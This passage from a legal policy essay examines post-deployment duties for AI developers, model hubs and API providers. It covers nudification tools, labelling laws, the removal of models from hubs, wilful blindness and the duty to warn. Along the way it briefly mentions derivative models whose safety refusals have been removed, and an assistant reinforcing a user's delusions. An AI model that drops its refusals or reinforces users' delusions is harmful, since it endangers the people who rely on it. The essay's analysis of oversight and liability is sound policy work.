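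It is less clear whether the ban applies directly to hubs. The AI Act's prohibitions generally concern placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. When a nudification tool is uploaded to a hub, the uploader is the most obvious person to have placed it on the market. The AI Act also preserves the Digital Services Act's liability protection for companies that store other people's content. And a LoRA may not count as an AI system by itself, because it does nothing without an image model and software to run it.

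The ban will therefore probably affect hubs mainly through notices, since people can now report a finished tool as a prohibited product. Hugging Face has more reason to worry about Spaces, which are working applications on its own servers, so a court may be less willing to treat the company as merely storing someone else's file.

### California's rule for download sites

California's AB 853, a 2025 amendment to the AI Transparency Act, sets a more specific rule for "GenAI hosting platforms", meaning sites that let Californians download a generative AI system's code or weights. From January 1, 2027, these platforms must not "knowingly" offer a system that doesn't place the hidden labels the Act requires in images, video and audio, according to the text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

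Despite the name, the definition leaves out hosting companies that run models but don't offer them for download. This is odd because these companies handle every picture the models produce and could add the label themselves.

The drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) show that the legislature added "knowingly" before passing the bill. Without it, a hub could have broken the law by storing a model it had never examined. Hugging Face has more than 2.9 million models, so it would have had to test many of them or stop accepting uploads from strangers. The legislature also dropped a proposed ban on tools designed mainly to remove the labels.

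The new wording leaves unclear what a hub has to know. Separate code often adds the label, so the weights alone may produce unlabelled pictures. Hugging Face's staff surely know this about open image models in general. If that general knowledge is enough, the company may have to remove a large part of its collection in January. If the law requires knowledge about a particular model, the company can wait for a complaint. The second reading is much more practical and seems closer to what the legislature intended when it added the word.

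The penalty is $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but AGORA's text doesn't include hubs in that rule. A developer that broke the law for a year could owe over $1.8 million, while a hub that knowingly offered one unlabelled model for a year might owe only $5,000. A court could still count violations another way, such as by the number of models.

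More of the models on a hub may also need labels now that SB 1000 has extended the labelling duty to less popular systems.

A clearer rule would require hubs to ask each uploader whether an image, video or audio model adds the labels, and to show the answer on the model's page. Hubs could then test the most popular models themselves. They already know which models are popular, and checking one takes little more than generating a picture and looking for the label.

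### Documentation, gates and warnings

Hubs could also check a model's documentation before publishing it. Srikumar and colleagues suggest reviewing whether it covers matters such as training data, known limitations and safe use. But they note that many people publish unfinished work and change it often, and that a hub that approves every upload could start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

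A hub with millions of models can't have staff read every description. Its software could require each uploader to supply a licence, a contact address and the name of the parent model, and staff could review the documentation once a model became popular. This would take honest uploaders a few minutes. Others could lie, but a false statement would give the hub a simple reason to remove the model.

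Parent names would be especially useful when somebody finds a defect. If Z.ai posted a warning about the insecure login pages in the earlier example, Hugging Face could automatically show it on the page of every version that names GLM-5.3 as its parent. It could also email people who had logged in to download one of those versions. An inspector could check the pages and the email records.

Requiring everyone to log in would get such warnings to more people, but it would end anonymous access to millions of harmless models. Hubs should therefore require a login only for models that people are likely to use in sensitive work such as medicine.

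Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosting services respond to uploaders who break the rules by issuing a warning, demanding changes, hiding the model from search results or suspending the account. They note that enforcement depends on logins, so it works better against people who upload models than against those who download them. Hubs should keep the uploader's account details, the complaint and the reasons for the decision for a fixed period after removing a model. Otherwise, a hub that quickly removes a model to protect a victim could destroy evidence the police need.

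NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, asks somewhat less of hubs. It suggests that they adopt terms of service that reduce the risk of misuse, and that they set up systems to monitor and report evidence of it. A hub can only do this monitoring by watching uploads and complaints. The draft also suggests that developers who publish weights work with hubs to deal with versions that are "intended to increase misuse". It covers deliberate misuse but not accidents, so a hub could follow it fully without warning clinics about a model that gets drug doses wrong.

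### What removal achieves

Other people usually have copies of a model by the time a hub removes it. The "Celebrity" models on Civitai had an average of about 430 downloads each. Users can also copy a model when they expect a hub to remove it. A hub can use a file's hash to block an identical upload, but not an altered one.

Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* objects that there is "no single kill switch" for open models, many of which run on a laptop. Removing a model from a hub will rarely stop a determined terrorist, but it is more useful against deepfakes, because people with little skill or patience cause much of the harm. Some of them will give up if the model no longer appears in search results, even though others could find a copy or make a new one.

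Hubs should therefore act before copies spread. When a hub receives a credible report of serious harm, it could suspend downloads while it investigates and restore them if the complaint is wrong. If an uploader advertises that a new version of a highly capable model no longer refuses dangerous requests, the hub could also hold back that version until someone has tested it. Such delays would be excessive for ordinary models.

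Mistaken removals also do harm. An actor may have agreed to let a studio publish a model of her face, and a researcher may need a faulty model to study the fault. Uploaders should be able to appeal to a person who can restore the file.

### Liability for hosting Chinese models

In summer 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. The dispute followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Stout, a White House adviser said the government had information that Moonshot had trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale.

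"Hosting" could mean running these models for customers or only storing the files, and the government could more easily defend a rule about running them. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions have the best chance in court. The emergency powers law that the government would probably use has an exemption for "informational materials," which would be an obstacle to banning a free file. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Sharma also doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has passed concerns the government's own purchases.

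A hosting company could comply with an order to stop running Chinese models, because it knows which models it offers. An inspector could check its catalogue. Applying the order to derivatives would be harder. If a firm in Texas fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen and publishes the result, the government would have to decide whether that is a Chinese model, and a hub could tell that it was based on Qwen only if the firm said so.

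The more serious objection is that such an order could make misuse harder to see. When an American company runs GLM-5.3, the requests go to a business that can filter them, close accounts and comply with an American court order. If the company drops the model, some customers will switch to an American model, but others will download the weights or send their data to Z.ai. The order also wouldn't stop the copying that officials complained about, which Stout attributes to weak security on American developers' own APIs.

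Supporters of restrictions reasonably worry that a foreign model could contain hidden flaws or censored answers. Testing would address that more directly than restrictions, and Sharma favours inspecting open and closed models alike. Liability would make more sense if it depended on the host's conduct. A host should be liable if it ignores clear evidence that a customer is using a model to attack people, or keeps running a version after a regulator has shown that it is dangerous, whichever country the model comes from.

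## Do duties based on knowledge reward developers who do not look?

Many post-deployment duties begin only when a developer learns of a problem. In the EU, a developer's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day it learns that its model was involved. California's rule on removed labels applies only to removals the developer knows about. These limits spare developers from duties they couldn't perform, but they also give developers a reason not to look for problems, because those who know less have fewer duties.

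### What a developer saves by not looking

Suppose a model causes ten serious incidents a year, each doing $2 million of harm. A developer that doesn't look hears of two of them, through complaints or the press. For $3 million a year, it could monitor well enough to find every incident and fix some of the causes in time, so that only six would happen. This would be worthwhile for society, because the total cost of harm and monitoring would fall from $20 million to $15 million.

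Now suppose the developer pays only for incidents it knows about, at $3 million each: $2 million in compensation and a $1 million fine. It pays $6 million if it doesn't monitor and $21 million if it does. Of the $15 million difference, $3 million is the cost of monitoring and $12 million is compensation and fines for the additional incidents it would find, so the developer would rather not monitor even if monitoring were free.

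Lawmakers could change the sums in several ways.

| Rule | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only for known incidents | $6 million | $21 million | Not looking |
| Constructive knowledge, if all eight hidden incidents come to light later | $30 million | $21 million | Looking |
| Constructive knowledge, if two of the eight come to light | $12 million | $21 million | Not looking |
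| A $10 million penalty for not monitoring | $16 million | $21 million | Not looking |
| No fines for incidents the developer finds and reports itself | $6 million | $15 million | Not looking |
| The penalty and the protection together | $16 million | $15 million | Looking |

Under constructive knowledge, the developer also pays for incidents that reasonable monitoring would have found. But someone still has to discover them, and monitoring costs the developer less than not monitoring only if more than five of the eight are discovered. That could happen with an API provider that keeps logs, since a victim's lawyers can demand them, but it is much less likely with downloaded copies of a model.

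A minimum duty to look avoids this problem, because an inspector can check for a monitoring system before anyone gets hurt. But the penalty would have to exceed $15 million by itself, or $9 million if the law also protects developers that report.

These numbers are invented, and real developers have other reasons to look, such as keeping their customers. But Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes the same incentive in American law. A company that investigates its risks can point to its diligence in court, but it also creates evidence that its product caused the harm and that it knew of the danger. That evidence can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation.

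Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose injuries they caused. If only four of the ten incidents in the example came to light, each would have to cost the developer more than $5.25 million, instead of $3 million, to make monitoring worthwhile. He doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and let independent parties check their work. The example supports his conclusion, because a penalty for not monitoring works even when no victim learns what happened.

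### When monitoring becomes evidence

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems flagged a ChatGPT user's account and the company banned it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the police but didn't, and that the user got around the ban with a second account. In February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

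The lawsuits rely heavily on what OpenAI had found. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a claim that the company was negligent because it didn't report an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning". British Columbia's government has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the suits, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them. That argument leaves open whether OpenAI's knowledge gave it a duty to warn anyone.

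The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, also used OpenAI's monitoring against it. They allege in their complaint that the company's system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son's messages, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

A company that had never scanned its users' conversations would have had no flags for the families to cite. They could still have argued that it should have scanned, but a warning in the company's own files is easier to prove. The families object to what OpenAI did after it scanned, not to the scanning, but a general counsel could still wrongly conclude from these cases that it is safer not to scan. Legal protection should therefore cover companies that report the dangers they find, but not those that do too little about them.

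OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A duty to report every violent conversation would lead companies to report many novelists and angry teenagers to the police. A better rule would require a person to review the most serious flags, refer specific and credible threats, and record the reasons for each decision. A court could then judge the decision without guessing why the company made it.

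### Wilful blindness and careless ignorance

Courts already have a doctrine, wilful blindness, for people who avoid the truth on purpose. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) defines it as deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that a firm knows is highly probable. A firm that merely fails to ask is negligent, and one that lacks reasonable systems for finding out may have constructive knowledge.

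In the 2011 US Supreme Court patent case *Global-Tech v. SEB*, for example, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found no problem. The Court still treated the company as knowing about the patent, because the company had believed that one probably existed and had acted to avoid learning of it.

Suppose an API provider's engineers suspect that a customer is running a fraud ring, and a manager forbids them to run a filter that would show whether they are right. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* argues that a decision not to run a feasible test can be evidence of wilful blindness. Export law bans much the same conduct under the name "self-blinding". But a provider that never thought of building the filter would be at most careless.

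The doctrine fits an open-weight releaser less well. Z.ai can be almost certain that somebody will misuse GLM-5.3 without having a belief about any particular attack. Companies also publish weights for many reasons unrelated to avoiding learning about misuse. An internal email that recommended publishing because nobody could then trace an attack to the company would make the doctrine fit better.

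Such a motive is plausible. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack must show which model the attacker used, which is often harder with a downloaded model than with an API that logs its use. The rule on causation can therefore favour releasing models for download, the riskier form of release. Williams and colleagues find surprisingly few verifiable examples of harm from modified models, and think the difficulty of proving a causal link may be one reason. A developer that cites the lack of proven harm may be relying on this difficulty.

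Few companies will write such an email, so constructive knowledge matters more in practice. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares AI safety logs to the radio receivers that let tugboat operators hear weather warnings. Once receivers were available, operators had a duty to listen, even if others in the industry didn't. The paper argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments likewise has a duty to act on them. An API provider couldn't defend itself by saying that its competitors don't analyse their logs either. The argument is weaker against a releaser, which has no comparable log to read.

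### Suppliers of components

A released model often ends up inside somebody else's product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, makes a component's supplier liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the product, and doing so makes the product defective and causes the harm.

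In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), Minnesota's highest court held that the maker of a ventilator's motor had no duty after the sale to warn the ventilator's users of a possible fire hazard. But the court allowed other claims against the company to go ahead, including one for negligence. A component maker can therefore be liable for what it sold without having to keep warning people it never dealt with.

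A federal judge in Florida applied the component rule to AI in May 2025, in a lawsuit over another teenager's suicide against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge held that Google would not be a component supplier if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the boy's mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and computing infrastructure and had helped to integrate its models, and the judge let that claim proceed. The ruling assumed that her allegations were true. The judge also accepted that Google's internal research on its models' dangers could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

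If other courts agree, publishing weights may not by itself make a developer liable as a component supplier, though weights are closer to a finished part than published research is. Sending engineers to help a software firm build a dosing assistant could make the developer liable. That liability is sensible when the engineers cause the fault, but it also gives a developer a reason to avoid working closely with customers, who could tell it how the model performs.

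### The duty to warn after a sale

Section 10 of the Restatement covers dangers that come to light after a sale. It applies even if the product wasn't defective when the customer bought it. A seller must warn if a reasonable seller would do so, which depends on four factors:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- the seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk
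- a warning can reach those people, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The victim has to prove all four factors. The Restatement isn't binding, but courts can adopt it. LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* summarises an Iowa case in which the court adopted the four factors and held that telling the jury to consider what was reasonable wasn't enough.

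The factors partly serve to limit the duty. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), Henderson and Twerski, who helped write the Restatement, called post-sale warnings a "monster duty" with no time limit, and joked that the words alone would make industry representatives turn white. Developers of open-weight models have the same worry about an open-ended duty, because people may keep using an old copy for years.

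Suppose researchers discover that a model used by clinics sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms.

| Factor | API provider | Open-weight releaser |
|---|---|---|
| Knows or should know | Yes, once it hears of the research, and perhaps earlier from its logs | Yes, once it hears of the research or should have read it |
| Can identify people to warn | Its customers, but often not the patients or nurses behind them | Hosting companies, makers of public derivatives and anyone who gave contact details |
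| Warning can reach them and they can act | Yes, by email, and the provider can also fix the model itself | Yes for those it can identify; other downloaders may never see a public notice |
| Risk justifies the burden | Almost certainly, because an email is cheap | Yes for emails and a public notice, but not for a search for every copy |

The API provider clearly has to warn its customers. The releaser's duty is weaker, but a court shouldn't dismiss it just because some downloaders are anonymous. Hosting companies that receive the warning could pass it on to their own customers.

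The second factor creates another incentive not to look, because a releaser that collects no contact details can say that it couldn't identify anyone to warn. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the releaser could reasonably have kept a list. The answer would usually be yes for a model that it promotes to hospitals.

States differ on how much a seller must find out. In New Jersey, the duty covers dangers that a manufacturer discovers or reasonably should discover after the product leaves its control, according to *After The Sale*, by the law firm Riker Danzig. The duty is narrower under the Restatement's official commentary, where constant monitoring is considered too burdensome for most sellers, but they are expected to investigate if they have reason to suspect a serious new risk. The argument about burden is unconvincing for an API provider, because software can analyse conversations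 cheaply.

OPB reports that Florida made a related claim in June, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous.

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would set a different rule. Developers would be liable for harm caused by inadequate warnings only if the victim proved that the developer knew of the risk, or reasonably should have foreseen it, when the product left its control. Open weights leave the developer's control when they are published. If the milligram fault were discovered a year later and nobody could have foreseen it at publication, the developer wouldn't be liable under this test, even if it then kept quiet. An API provider's model arguably never leaves its control, so the test could cover what the provider learns much later.

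The bill does encourage developers to test before release. It would also make them strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, however careful they had been. It exempts harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Developers now anticipate that people will remove a model's refusals, so this exception may protect them less than it appears to. Congress could improve the bill by adding a duty to warn of serious faults that developers learn of after release.

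### Is chosen blindness a decision to answer for?

MacCarthy calls publishing weights "a separate business decision" that shouldn't affect a developer's duty to reduce risks. The same argument could apply to zero data retention, which a provider offers partly to win customers. If a company profits from an arrangement that leaves it unable to see harm, there is a good argument that it should bear some of the cost.

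Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, goes further, arguing that companies that run AI assistants owe users duties like those of a trustee, because users come to rely on the companies over months and can't protect themselves. These include a duty to find out about harm. For example, a user may not notice that an assistant is gradually reinforcing their delusions, but the company could detect the pattern across many users. In Lange's view, the company does wrong if it could detect the pattern but doesn't, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. He leaves open what this means for models that people run themselves.

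Courts may be reluctant to judge the original choice. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts that courts in negligence cases will ask whether companies used well-established safety techniques, not whether they should have built such a system at all. It therefore presents strict liability as a way to hold companies liable for that earlier choice. Ramakrishnan disagrees and thinks a jury could find it negligent to release a model that remains too dangerous. He also warns that strict liability strengthens the incentive not to look, because it makes evidence of harm even more costly to a developer. He has the better argument where harm is hard to trace to a model, because even strict liability can't make a company pay for an attack that nobody links to its model.

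Users also have good reasons to choose arrangements that limit what developers can see. Slater notes that people who run software locally can keep sensitive data on their own machines and don't need continuing permission from a central company. A newspaper may want zero data retention so that its AI provider keeps no record of whom it is investigating. A law that treated these arrangements as suspicious would push such users towards services that monitor them more closely.

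Even Lange accepts that a duty to know gives a company more power over its users, because it must watch them closely enough to see things they can't see themselves. A duty to watch would be worse for open-weight models. Developers would have to add software that reports on users, and criminals would remove it while hospitals and ordinary people remained under surveillance.

Privacy and independence are good reasons not to watch individual users, but they don't justify ignoring a letter from a doctor, refusing to read published research, or skipping tests on the developer's own copy of the model, since those tests reveal nothing about anybody. Investigating a company's motives is slow and often inconclusive, so the law should usually judge what the company did to make up for what it chose not to see. A provider with zero data retention can filter requests as they arrive and ask the customer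 to keep records. A developer that publishes its model can test modified versions first. Neither should have to give a reason for choosing not to see how its model is used, unless there is evidence that it wanted to hide harm.

### A fair minimum duty to look

A minimum duty should reflect what each party can learn without spying on people.

| Party | What it should do | What it need not do |
|---|---|---|
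| API provider | Screen requests automatically for grave harm, have a person review serious flags, and regularly analyse overall patterns of use | Have staff read ordinary conversations, or store every prompt |
| Hosting company | The same, for highly capable models it runs | Inspect models that customers run on rented machines |
| Open-weight releaser | Answer reports, test reported faults on its own copy, and regularly check research, incident databases and popular derivatives | Track downloaded copies |
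| Model hub | Read notices, and test popular models for faults that the files can reveal | Watch what people do after downloading |
| Deployer | Review complaints, and keep enough records to investigate serious harm | Monitor other firms' products |
| Downstream modifier | Run basic safety tests before publishing, and answer reports | Search for misuse of its version |

Once a report arrives, each party should also find out what it reasonably can, as device makers must.

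Companies will sometimes say that even this is too expensive. Lange proposes that independent reviewers with access to a company's monitoring systems and cost estimates should check such claims and be free to publish what they find. Such a review would suit a large API provider but would cost a small releaser more than the monitoring itself. An inspector could instead send a small releaser a test fault report and see whether anyone replies.

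Volunteers need an even lighter rule. Slater cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and has lighter requirements for some organisations that support such software. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model to write poetry should only have to provide a contact address and act on credible reports of serious harm, taking the model down if necessary. A company that sells services built on its open model should do everything in the releaser's row and also monitor its own service as an API provider would.
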